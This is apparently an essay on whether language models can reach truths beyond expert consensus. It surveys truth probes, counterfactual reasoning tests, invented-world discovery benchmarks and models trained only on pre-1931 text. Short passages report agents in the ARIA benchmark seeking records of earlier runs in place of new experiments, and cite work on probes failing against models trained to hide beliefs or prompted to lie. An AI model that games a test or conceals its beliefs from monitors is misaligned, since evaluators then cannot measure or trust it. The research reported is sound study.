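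Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that consistency cannot single out truth. For any rule *h* that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, setting $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$ makes both terms of the loss zero. One such rule assigns 1 when most people would answer yes. Popular belief about a clear yes-or-no question is as consistent under negation as truth is, and so is the belief of any political group or religion.

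The proof shows that such probes exist, and experiments showed that the method finds them. Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many of the resulting probes detected which word had been added, while accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. In another version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert with whom "everyone agrees", and stated her opinion of each review, which was chosen at random. The probes predicted this artificial consensus instead of the review's verdict, although Farquhar and colleagues point out that they may have detected only whether Alice's opinion matched the appended answer. Probes trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the model's activations still contained the information about the reviews.

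### Evidence from newer models

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) suggests that predicting text might produce a truth direction because false statements occur together, so a model can predict better by expecting more of them after it has read one. In a collection of news articles, annotators marked as false about 2.1% of the events they could judge with certainty. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if false events were distributed randomly.

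Mistakes that nearly everyone shares would not cluster like this. In 1900, the ether appeared in the most careful physics journals, next to accurate measurements. A direction that the model learned from such clustering would probably mark the ether's existence as true.

Researchers also disagree about how far any one direction generalises. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, probes fitted to simple facts also worked on pairs of facts joined by "and", and somewhat less well on pairs joined by "or". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 open models and found that no common method gave a reliable, transferable direction. In some settings, asking the model worked better. They also found a separate signal for statements that are neither true nor false. If a model represents an unsettled scientific claim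 this way, a probe with only two categories would misclassify the claim as true or false.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them probes, on 31 open models whose prompts gave them reasons to lie. The detectors were more accurate on more capable models. But on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, both probes were much less accurate. A probe that works on ordinary truths and prompted lies may therefore not detect an unusual belief, such as one that differs from consensus and that the model keeps hidden.

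### The identification problem

Nobody can label the statements on which the current consensus is wrong, because if others accepted those labels, the consensus would change. Experts who label statements today therefore mark as "true" the same statements that experts accept, so no amount of such data can show whether a probe detects truth or expert acceptance.

Researchers also use statements that are among the least disputed. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits its probes to 1,600 statements about Spanish translations, number comparisons, cities and other general facts. It keeps only the probes that separate true from false statements almost perfectly on this training set. This is sensible quality control, but a probe for consensus would pass it as easily as a probe for truth, because consensus is almost always correct on statements like these.

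Suppose that experts label 10,000 more varied statements and unknowingly get 50 wrong. A perfect truth probe would agree with 99.5% of the labels, while a perfect consensus probe would agree with all of them. Choosing the probe that agreed with more labels would therefore mean rejecting the truth probe because it correctly disagreed with the experts' 50 errors.

### Partial ways round it

Questions about popular myths that experts reject can help distinguish truth from what most people believe. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that on TruthfulQA, a set of such questions, probes trained with labels scored 0.80–0.94, where 1 is perfect. Methods based on the model's output scored 0.44–0.64, because the models confidently gave the popular wrong answer. On three sets of ordinary questions, asking one of the models whether an answer was true worked about as well as a probe. So models can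 contain the correct answer while repeating the myth, although part of the probes' advantage could come from patterns in the test, where "no" is often right. But experts had already corrected these myths in writing, so a probe for expert opinion would score equally well. Contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels to specify which kind of belief to find, scored 0.54–0.85.

Superseded beliefs can help test whether a model distinguishes truth from what experts used to think. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compares falsehoods that Darwin or another historical figure would have accepted with falsehoods on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. In Llama 3.3 70B, the direction that separates these two groups is almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003 (identical directions would have a cosine of 1). The model therefore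 represents whether people believed a claim at the time separately from whether the claim is true.

The same paper trained the model on answers written in the voices of historical figures. The model took on their identities, but the probe's scores for their false beliefs rose by only 0.05, to 0.43, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. A score of 0.43 is high for false statements, but statements the figures would have rejected scored about the same, so it probably reflects the plausible wording or the topic more than the beliefs' past popularity. The paper acknowledges that its probes may track likelihood or coherence.

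All of this concerns a model whose training data includes the refutation of the ether. Such a model can represent the old consensus as false by relying on the new one, which a vintage model, trained only on text from before the refutation, could not do.

Questions with computable answers don't rely on expert opinion. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $2.30 together and the bat costs $2 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 30 cents, but it costs 15. Researchers could generate thousands of such puzzles with new numbers and fit a probe to the calculated answers. This would separate the two reporters, since a human simulator would give the common wrong answer. The comparisons that Marks and Tegmark used are also computable, but almost nobody gets them wrong, so a translator and a simulator would give the same answers.

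The remaining difficulty is applying the probe to questions whose answers nobody can compute. A probe could match the computed answer where there is one and expert opinion everywhere else, and it would still fit the puzzles perfectly. This would be less plausible, though still possible, if a direction learned from puzzles also worked on popular myths and superseded science. Burns and colleagues add that the model must actually evaluate a statement as it reads it, because a probe can't recover a conclusion that the model could reach but hasn't.

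### What a model believes and what is true

A direct translator would report what the model believes, which can be wrong. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on true and false statements and applied them to the models' own answers. The probes seemed to track whether the model believed an answer rather than whether it was correct, and their scores predicted when a model would take back an answer.

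*Believe It or Not* (2025) tests what those beliefs depend on by implanting false facts in models, either through the prompt or by training on synthetic documents that assert them. Standard truth probes then classified the implanted claims much as they classified true ones, although only the text that the models received had changed. These beliefs fail Nozick's first condition for tracking the truth, because the probes marked the claims as true when they were false. Even a perfect probe would detect only what a model accepts, so if a model of 1904 had accepted the ether, the probe would correctly report that belief even though the ether does not exist.

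A probe could still show that a model departs from consensus internally while repeating it in its answers, which would be evidence against the claim that models can only repeat consensus. Someone would then have to check whether those departures track the truth. In the earlier example of 10,000 labels with 50 mistakes, a truth probe that is right 97% of the time on good and bad labels alike would disagree with about 347 labels and be right in about 49 of those cases, or 14%. A consensus probe that makes random errors 3% of the time would disagree with about 300 labels and be right in one or two cases. The two probes would agree with the labels almost equally often (96.5% and 97%). But if scientists settled 100 of each probe's disagreements with new experiments, they should find about 14 in favour of the truth probe and usually none or one in favour of the consensus probe.

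## Reasoning under rules the training data did not contain

A probe can find only conclusions that a model has already reached. To correct a mistaken consensus, a model must reach conclusions that are not in its training data, and sometimes it must reason from rules that contradict that data. Researchers test this by changing one rule of a familiar task so that a recalled answer would be wrong, or by inventing worlds whose laws are not in the training data.

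### Three meanings of "out of distribution"

Researchers call a question out of distribution when it differs from the training data. The difference can take three forms:

1. New inputs: the model applies familiar steps to something it has not seen, such as adding 48,171 and 29,562 when that sum is nowhere in its corpus.
2. New combinations: every step is familiar, but no training document put the steps together in this way.
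3. New rules: one of the steps works differently from anything in the corpus.

A model can overturn a consensus without any new rules. Books of Galileo's time contain many arguments that a theory is wrong because its predictions don't match what people observe. Galileo applied this old form of argument to a new input, his observation of the phases of Venus, and concluded that Ptolemy was wrong, which contradicted most of the astronomy in print. Zahavy's example of general relativity is different because the hard part was finding a new premise to reason from. So a model that could handle new inputs and new combinations, but never new rules, could still correct many mistakes.

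Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, propose a measure of how far a test is from the training data. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions, *P* and *Q*, give to any one set *A* of questions:

$$\Delta=\sup_A|P(A)-Q(A)|$$

This is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. They then prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

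$$R_{\text{test}}\le \hat R_{\text{train}}+2B\Delta+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected loss on the test, $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ the average loss on the *n* training examples, and *B* the largest possible loss. The bound allows errors to grow with distance, but it does not show that they do. Once Δ reaches 0.5, the middle term alone equals the worst possible loss, so the bound holds for every model however good or bad. And if we train a model on half of all pairs of numbers and test it on the other half, Δ is already 1, although a model that had learned to add would get every sum right. The question has to be settled by experiment.

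Developers of commercial models rarely disclose the training corpus, so experimenters cannot easily check whether it contained a given task. Even with full access, the answer would depend on how narrowly the task is defined, since a particular sum in base 9 may appear on no web page even though hundreds of pages teach base 9. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) concede that they can never be certain how rare their altered conditions are. For example, models coped fairly well when north and south were swapped on a map, possibly because some plotting software also inverts the vertical axis.

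Researchers have two main ways round this. They can train a small model on data they control completely, or they can invent rules and keep them secret. (A vintage model asked to write Python, a language that appeared long after its cutoff, offers another, which the next section covers.)

### Adding in base 9

An example is the sum 57 + 26 in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries at nine instead of ten.

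| | Recalled, as if in base 10 | Derived, in base 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand column | 7 + 6 is one ten and 3 | 7 + 6 is one nine and 4 |
| Left-hand column | 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 | 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 |
| Answer | 83 | 84 |

We can check the second answer by converting to base 10. In base 9, 57 means 5 × 9 + 7 = 52 and 26 means 2 × 9 + 6 = 24. They add up to 76, which is 8 × 9 + 4, or 84 in base 9. The procedure is the one children learn at school, with 9 in place of 10, so a model that understood it should manage both versions. The sum has to involve carrying, because a sum without it, such as 23 + 14 = 37, has the same answer in both bases. This is true of about a quarter of randomly chosen pairs of two-digit numbers.

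Wu and colleagues gave four models, including GPT-4, a thousand two-digit additions in each of several bases. GPT-4 got 100% right in base 10 and 23.4% in base 9. When the prompt told it to think step by step, it got 98.2% in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. It mostly interpreted the base-9 instruction correctly, since it gave the right answer 90% of the time when asked which number comes next in that base.

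GPT-4's accuracy also followed how common each base is in writing, as the argument from corpus frequency predicts. Without step-by-step prompting, it scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, both of which programmers use, but only 38.4% in base 11. Closeness to base 10 doesn't explain this pattern, because GPT-4 should then have done best in bases 9 and 11.

GPT-4 was doing more than looking up sums, however. Its accuracy in base 9 rose to 48.1% with one worked example in the prompt and to 88.4% with sixteen. Sixteen examples cannot contain the answers to a thousand questions, so the model must have been applying a procedure that the examples helped it get right. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting coexist in varying proportions.

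They found similar gaps in most of their eleven tasks. These are some of GPT-4's results with step-by-step prompting:

| Task | Altered rule | Usual version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's output | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops start in each other's places | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |

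On the chess task, GPT-4 did little better than guessing, which would score 50%. The logic task is closer to the problem of consensus, because the model has to reason from premises that its training data contradicts. GPT-4 kept most of its accuracy on this task, but Wu and colleagues point out a possible shortcut. They made premises false by replacing words, for instance turning a statement about dogs into one about headphones, and a model could swap the original words back in.

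Some premises in the original logic problems happened to be false or uncertain. All four models were right more often when they judged the premises true, and also when the correct answer matched their judgment of the conclusion. Neither factor affects whether an argument is valid. A model with this bias will tend to reject a sound argument for an unpopular conclusion, much as people do.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) tested the mildest kind of change, new inputs. It varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems, and one version added an irrelevant remark. Zhao and colleagues cite it as evidence that such changes can substantially reduce accuracy, even though the required reasoning stays the same. We would say that a person who could solve a problem about 12 apples but not the same problem about 17 had not understood it.

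These results describe models from 2023 and 2024 and may not apply to current ones. They do show that a high score on a standard test can overstate how well a model reasons. Wu and colleagues did not test people, who would probably also be slower in base 9, but they expect that people would answer correctly given enough time.

### New combinations of familiar steps

Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem of undisclosed data by training models from scratch on an artificial task. The models had to transform short strings of letters and write out each step, as in a chain of thought. One of the two main operations replaces every letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA.

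In one experiment, the training data contained three of the four possible pairs of operations: replacing twice, replacing then moving, and moving then replacing. The test was to move twice, which should turn APPLE into PPLEA and then PLEAP. Models produced a completely correct chain every time on the pairs they had trained on, but only 0.01% of the time on the new pair. When the test included an operation that was absent from training, they never produced one.

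On the new pair, the written steps were right in every case, but the final answer was almost always wrong. The models apparently moved the first letter correctly and then finished as they would have for the most similar pair in their training data. The opposite happened when Zhao and colleagues trained models only on replacing then moving and tested them on moving then replacing. Both orders turn APPLE into CCYRN, and the models always gave that answer, but they wrote out the intermediate step for the wrong order. In both cases, the written steps were a poor guide to how the model had reached its answer.

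The experiment is less clear evidence that the models cannot combine familiar steps. In the three training pairs, a move in first position was always followed by a replacement, so a model could ignore the second instruction after "move" without increasing its loss. Nothing in the data favoured learning that the two instructions are independent. The models learned the new pair quickly when examples of it were added as only about 0.015% of the data. This suggests that they had already learned the operations, but that the original training had not rewarded applying the same one twice.

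Critics of such experiments object that results from small models trained from scratch are weak evidence about large ones. Zhao and colleagues anticipated this objection by training models of between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and found similar failures at every size. They also trained two existing models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the letter task, and both failed in similar ways.

That answers the objection about size, but commercial models differ more in their training data. Their corpora contain a huge variety of instructions in many orders, so a model that ignored the second of two instructions would often predict badly. Further training on narrow data can cause the same error in a model that did not make it before. The experiment is good evidence that models need not learn a general rule when a narrower one fits the data equally well. Only tests of models trained on a large part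 of everything people have written can show how often this happens to them.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns this law. They trained a 109-million-parameter model on 10 million simulated solar systems. The data contained only positions, not human opinions, so a mistaken consensus could not have caused any failure.

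The model predicted planets' positions in solar systems it had never seen almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Vafa and colleagues then gave it a little further training to predict the force on each planet. If the model had been using something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough. Newton's formula is

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant. The model's forces were poor. A program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and all of them were nonsense. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and ignored distance altogether. Given the true masses and positions, a very simple prediction method led the same program to Newton's formula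 every time, so the test was fair in that respect.

An experiment with the board game Othello gave a similar result. A model was trained on lists of moves and then trained further to reconstruct the board. The boards it produced were often wrong but had the same legal moves as the real ones. It seemed to have learned as much about the board as it needed to predict the next move.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure with the orbits to how Vafa and colleagues had presented the data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token. The model therefore began training with no information about which intervals were close together in space, and by the end it had learned only roughly how they were arranged. An inverse-square law is hard to find without reliable distances.

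Liu and colleagues trained new models on the coordinates as ordinary numbers, adding random noise to the inputs to make the models more robust. They then varied how many past positions a model could see. With 100 positions, the model resembled Kepler, in that a linear probe could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse from its activations almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, it resembled Newton, in that the probe could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well.

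This shows that such networks can represent a force, but it is weaker evidence that they will discover one unaided. The researchers chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two, and they knew which quantity to look for with the probe. Models given more positions predicted orbits more accurately, so a developer who wanted the lowest error would have chosen a Keplerian model. The tests also differ, because a probe can show that information about force is present, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model uses it on a new task.

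Neither simulation contained much that would favor Newton's law over Kepler's laws. Vafa and colleagues left out the small pulls that planets exert on each other, so every orbit was a perfect ellipse and Kepler's geometry fully described the positions. Newton could compare the moon with objects falling on Earth, a connection that his law explained and Kepler's did not. A training set with comets, pendulums and planets that disturb each other would have better tested whether prediction leads to a general law.

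Vafa and colleagues also tested three commercial models from mid-2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and asked it to fill in the rest, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. Newton's law was in the models' training data, and all three could have stated it if asked, but they did not recognise where it applied. However, the trial covered only five solar systems and required 450 numbers in a single answer, a task for which a physicist would use a program.

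### Finding hidden laws by experiment

To test discovery directly, researchers need a truth that the model could not have read. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues restate landmark scientific ideas as puzzles without the terms of their field and ask models to reconstruct the solutions. This prevents a model from answering by matching a familiar name. But the original discovery is still in the training data, and a model that recognises the problem under its new description can recall the rest. Success would therefore show that the model can match a problem's structure to one it has read about, which is more than recitation but may fall short of discovery.

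Researchers can test a model on invented laws that its training data did not contain. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes an experiment by ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. ARIA built five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth, and had an AI system called Albert try to find them. Albert consists of several copies of a language model in different roles. One takes initial measurements with the world's three to six instruments, another proposes hypotheses and experiments to test them, a third chooses which to test, and a fourth carries out the experiment. The cycle repeats until Albert submits a theory or has run for 24 hours.

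Hunter had argued that a model that predicts words could also choose experiments, and this system does so. ARIA published the scores of two recent models:

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | All five rules | Two rules |
| Causal relationships | All but one | All |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | At most three of five in each | At most three of five in each |

The last three worlds contained some rules that no model found. Scores rose considerably over the six months before publication in June 2026, but the two leading models had different strengths, so success in one world does not imply a general ability to find laws.

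The scoring was generous. Each model had three attempts at each world, and only the best counted. A system that found every rule in one attempt out of three, on average, would have a 70% chance of a perfect score. ARIA gave no credit for partly correct rules, but it did not penalise wrong ones. A theory with five true rules and fifteen false ones would score as well as one with only the five true rules, even though a scientist might have to test all twenty to find the true ones. The benchmark therefore measures how many true rules a system finds, but not how many of its proposed rules are false.

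GPT and Gemini models also judged the submitted theories, though people checked many of the results. ARIA has kept the rules secret to keep them out of future training data, so outsiders cannot tell how strange the rules are. For example, an inverse-cube law of gravity would be false on Earth, but its form would be familiar to any physicist. ARIA worries that if models help to build such worlds, the worlds may suit the models.

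In early runs, some agents looked for records of previous attempts instead of doing new experiments. ARIA calls this smart behaviour, since old results are useful evidence, but it had to isolate the runs to prevent it. Otherwise, agents could easily have passed a test of discovery by reading earlier results.

Even with these reservations, the results count against the strong form of premise 4, that a model's reasoning is reproduced text. If the isolation worked, no text available to GPT-5.5 stated the five laws of the chemistry world, and the model is very unlikely to have named all five by chance. It did reproduce a method that many books describe, in which one proposes explanations, chooses experiments and revises the theory.

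ARIA does not explain why scores in the virtual worlds rose so quickly. Part of the reason may be reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, which a later section covers. Giving systems extra software does not reliably help. In a separate ARIA test, systems had to find the best mixture of 40 invented compounds, and letting them write programs or keep notes between attempts helped surprisingly little.

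Albert's worlds resemble a mistaken consensus in that anything the model learned in training about chemistry or gravity may be wrong there. But the model's first measurements show that the world differs from Earth, so it has little reason to keep applying Earth's laws. A closer parallel to 1633 would give the model textbooks written for the invented world that all state the same false law, along with instruments accurate enough to reveal the error.

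## Predicting discoveries and events after the training cutoff

In 1930 most geologists taught that the continents had never moved, and a model trained only on text from before 1931 would have learned its geology from their books. We now know that they were wrong, so we can check such a model's answers independently of the consensus it learned. We can't yet do this for present-day beliefs.

Not every mistake of 1930 makes a fair question, however, because the evidence available at the time differed from case to case:

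| Common expert belief in 1930 | What scientists found later | What the evidence of 1930 supported |
|---|---|---|
| Continents stay where they are | They move (most geologists accepted this in the 1960s) | Taking movement seriously: Alfred Wegener had matched fossils and rocks across the Atlantic, but could not explain what pushed the continents |
| Genes consist of protein | They consist of DNA (strong evidence from 1944) | Neither: Frederick Griffith had shown in 1928 that some substance from dead bacteria could alter living ones, but not which substance |
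| Human cells have 48 chromosomes | They have 46 (1956) | 48, the best count anyone had published |

Only the question about continents tests whether a model can weigh evidence against a consensus. If a model with a 1930 training cutoff confidently answered that people have 46 chromosomes, the most likely explanation would be that its corpus included a later text, so questions like that one are useful for detecting such contamination.

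In *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Djajadikerta describes how the physician William Farr mapped deaths in London's 1849 cholera outbreak and found that they fell with height above the Thames. Farr blamed foul air collecting on low ground, but the low districts were also closer to contaminated river water. Djajadikerta argues that a model trained on Farr's records could have predicted which districts would suffer next, but could not have found the cause, because nobody had recorded the right variable.

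London's libraries held evidence about cholera that Farr's tables did not. John Snow had argued in 1849 that cholera spread through water, and in 1854 he recorded which company supplied each house where someone died. Houses supplied from a polluted stretch of the Thames had 315 deaths per 10,000 houses, and those supplied from further upstream had 37. A committee of the General Board of Health rejected his explanation in 1855. A model with a cutoff at the end of that year could be trained on the writings of Farr, Snow and the committee, and we could test whether its answers agreed with Snow's evidence.

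### The Einstein test

According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test for artificial general intelligence at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He suggested training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. He defines artificial general intelligence as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

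The cutoff year affects what the test measures. Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to calculate how far the sun should bend starlight. Zahavy, who thinks models are incapable of inventing new premises, gives this idea as his main example. A system trained on text up to 1911 could read the idea rather than invent it. Finding the equations that relate matter to the curvature of space and time would still be very hard, but testing whether a model could come up with the idea itself requires a cutoff of 1906. An English corpus would also contain little of the relevant work, because Einstein wrote in German, and Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had set out the mathematics he needed in French.

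Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*, had proposed a similar test a year before Hassabis spoke. An article with the same main title by Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) turns the idea into a procedure:

1. The developers give the testers the system's design and training procedure.
2. A committee of experts picks a past breakthrough and assembles everything known before it. The system may train on this collection and consult it later, but has no other source of knowledge.
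3. The testers describe the problems that scientists of the time had not solved, taking care not to hint at which facts turned out to matter.
4. If the system asks for an experiment that was possible at the time, a team of experts supplies the result. If the experiment was not possible, the system may design another approach, and the team has to carry it out.
5. The run ends when the system reports success, gives up, or asserts a wrong answer. To pass, it must produce something formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

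It is hard to describe the unsolved problems without revealing part of their solutions, as the article's own example shows. For special relativity, it suggests asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed this by 1904. It became something to explain because Einstein's theory predicted it, and experimenters first confirmed it directly in 1938. The question would therefore give the system a large part of the answer.

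Einstein would have failed under the rule that a wrong answer ends the run. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a theory of gravity with the wrong equations. Newton's theory left 43 arcseconds per century of the motion of Mercury's orbit unexplained, and theirs accounted for only about 18 of them. Einstein defended that theory for two years before he found the right one.

It is also not entirely clear what counts as "formally equivalent." Djajadikerta points out that Lorentz's ether theory and Einstein's special relativity at first explained the known data about equally well. After Henri Poincaré corrected Lorentz's equations in 1905, the two theories made the same predictions. A system that reached those equations might pass the test without giving up the mistaken belief in the ether.

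Testers can also give away part of a discovery through the data. WAM's *NYU Abu Dhabi study shows AI can rediscover fundamental physics laws* (2026) describes how physicists applied fairly simple AI methods to particle data from the 1950s and 1960s. Among dozens of particles, the methods found patterns that had taken people decades to identify. How impressive this is depends on which properties the data listed. Strangeness, one of the quantities physicists use to sort particles into families, is a concept that theorists invented in 1953, so a table that included it would already contain part of the discovery.

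Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, support historical tests, but they think AI systems mainly lack the ability to judge which question is worth years of work, which this procedure does not test. They consider new ideas easy to produce and this judgement hard. Scientists rarely write down how they make it, so models have little text to learn it from. Because the Einstein test gives the system its question, a pass would not show that the system could have chosen that question. Wolf had wanted his version of the test to examine this ability by checking whether a model began to ask the right questions about a discovery it had not read about.

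Shalyt and colleagues also argue that training pulls models towards the consensus. Next-token prediction and human approval both favour work that looks sound to people in the field, and revolutionary work looks wrong to them until it succeeds. They want systems that can keep an unpopular hypothesis while collecting evidence for and against it. Their account of how training tends to work is reasonable, but they don't measure how strong the pull is. A vintage model could help measure this, since we could count how often its default answers follow a consensus that its training data gives good reason to doubt.

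### What a pass or a failure would prove

The main alternative explanation for a pass is that the answer leaked into the corpus. Suppose that 1,000 different models take the test and 20 of them are able to invent general relativity, of which 10 succeed. Of the other 980, suppose that one in ten has a leak in its corpus and that 80% of these can use it. That gives 78 false passes, so only 10 of the 88 passes, or about 11%, would be genuine. If leaks affected one corpus in a thousand instead, about 93% of passes would be genuine. (All these numbers are invented, but they show why the checks for leaks matter more than the grading.)

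Asking for predictions is a better check. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), by a theoretical physicist who has helped train models, distinguishes between explaining a known result and predicting a new one. General relativity gave the right figure for Mercury's orbit without any adjustment, but astronomers had known that figure for decades. Stronger evidence came from observations of a 1919 eclipse, which showed starlight bending by about twice the Newtonian amount, as the theory had predicted.

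For a model with a 1911 cutoff, the eclipse is still in the future. Testers can ask it how far the sun bends light, compare the answer with existing measurements, and then ask for the derivation. If the figure had leaked into the training data from a stray encyclopedia page, the model might state it correctly but would have much more trouble deriving it from its own equations or working out what would change if the sun were twice as heavy.

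A failure would prove much less, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 failed the same test. Testing the model on a series of smaller discoveries would come close to a fair comparison with human scientists, since we know roughly how many people made each one and how long it took them. A model that found the easier ones but missed general relativity would resemble an ordinary good scientist, while one that missed them all would resemble the 1633 model that Felin and Holweg imagined. Shalyt and colleagues add that if systems did well on historical tests and in artificial worlds but still made no comparable discovery about the real world, the remaining laws of physics might be too complicated or impossible to test.

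### What talkie predicts

Levine and colleagues built talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model with a training cutoff of 1930, partly to study questions like these. They first measured the model's surprise (its loss in bits per byte) on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the New York Times feature "On This Day", covering the 1840s to 2010. Average surprise rose after the cutoff, most steeply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

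This shows that the cutoff had an effect, but the probability a model assigns to a single description is a crude measure of foresight. A model trained on text up to 1930 will assign a low probability to a sentence about a satellite launch partly because the words are unfamiliar, even if it would have assigned a high probability to rockets eventually reaching space. To separate unfamiliar wording from unexpected events, we could pair each true description with a false one in similar words and compare the probabilities the model assigns them. For example, "Germany and Austria unite in 1938" and "Germany and Austria remain separate in 1938" differ mainly in the outcome they describe.

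Open-ended questions produce more vivid answers, but these are harder to score. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that when talkie was asked whether a second world war was coming, it answered that the madness of 1914–1918 had passed. But it also named possible flashpoints, including China and Japan, and Japan invaded Manchuria in September 1931. An answer that predicts peace and also names flashpoints, without giving probabilities, will be partly right whatever happens.

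Talkie predicts that steamships will connect London and New York in ten days in 2026, but the fastest liners already crossed the Atlantic in under five days in 1930, its training cutoff. The forecast is probably outdated because so much of the corpus is decades older than the cutoff. A model with this lag will do badly on tests of prediction regardless of how well it reasons.

Levine and colleagues also tested whether models trained on text from before 1931 could write Python, a programming language that first appeared in 1991. They used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, showed the models a few example programs, and counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct. This is a generous measure, because a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would solve a problem 63% of the time. The pre-1931 models still did far worse than models trained on the web,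 though they improved slowly with size.

All the correct programs were single simple lines or small changes to the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and the model changed a plus sign to a minus to write the decoding function. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a model could also swap the sign by chance in 100 attempts. We could test this by counting how often the model makes the same change when asked to copy the function.

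Levine and colleagues trained a second model with the same design and amount of computation as talkie, but on modern web text, to find out how much of talkie's weakness comes from its corpus. Talkie did nearly as well as the modern model on language and numbers, but was further behind on general knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap. The researchers suspect the rest comes from poor transcription of the old text and the subjects it covers.

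The twin would also be a useful control for the Einstein test. Its corpus almost certainly contains explanations of general relativity. If the twin cannot derive the bending of light after training on them, a vintage model of the same size has no realistic chance of inventing the theory, so we would learn nothing from testing it.

### Leaked text and modern judges

Talkie's developers published an answer in which the model named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed three of his laws. Roosevelt took office in 1933, so text from after the training cutoff must have entered the corpus. The model dated two of the laws to 1935, although Congress passed them in 1933. Such errors are a problem for tests of discovery, because a small model's flawed reproduction of a leaked page can look like real foresight, which we would also expect to get some details wrong.

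Levine and colleagues had tried to prevent leaks by scoring each document for short word sequences that did not belong to the period. This catches a misdated modern book more easily than an old book with one modern footnote. The University of Zurich team behind Ranke-4B, another family of vintage models, leaves out sources with unreliable dates and assumes the latest date when a document has several possible ones. It also checks that its models learn facts from before the cutoff and not from after it. That check can find a leak about a famous event but could easily miss one paragraph on an obscure experiment.

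Transcription causes a different difficulty, because software has to convert a scanned image of every page from before 1931 into text. In controlled experiments, models trained on the output of conventional software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription programs based on AI models make fewer mistakes, but Levine and colleagues found that they tend to insert modern facts into old pages, which can contaminate the corpus.

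Post-training can also introduce later knowledge. A model from 2026 judged talkie's answers, and in the last stage talkie trained on conversations between itself and Claude Opus 4.6. A judge can pass on later knowledge without stating it. If the judge gave slightly higher marks to answers in which continents move, talkie could learn to give such answers even with no text about plate tectonics in its corpus. *Pretraining Language Models on Historical Text* (2026), which describes TypewriterLM, uses a form of post-training that constrains the wording of the model's responses to keep them consistent with the period. Levine and colleagues hope eventually to use vintage models as the judges. For now, the base model is safer to test on disputed questions, as long as the test doesn't require a conversation.

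### What small models can and cannot show

Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis (2026), which Shalyt and colleagues cite as a recent attempt at the historical test, examines discovery more directly. Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and put later physical observations in the prompt, so the model had to explain experimental results but didn't have to devise the experiments. *GPT-1905* is a version with a later cutoff and 3.29 billion parameters, and its corpus includes Max Planck's early work, in which energy comes in fixed amounts. Comparing the two versions could show how much Planck's work helps.

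The choice of observations is also a hint. In 1902 Philipp Lenard found that brighter light knocks more electrons out of a metal but doesn't make them faster. If someone picks this result out of thousands of published measurements and asks a model what it implies about light, the choice itself suggests that something is wrong with the wave theory.

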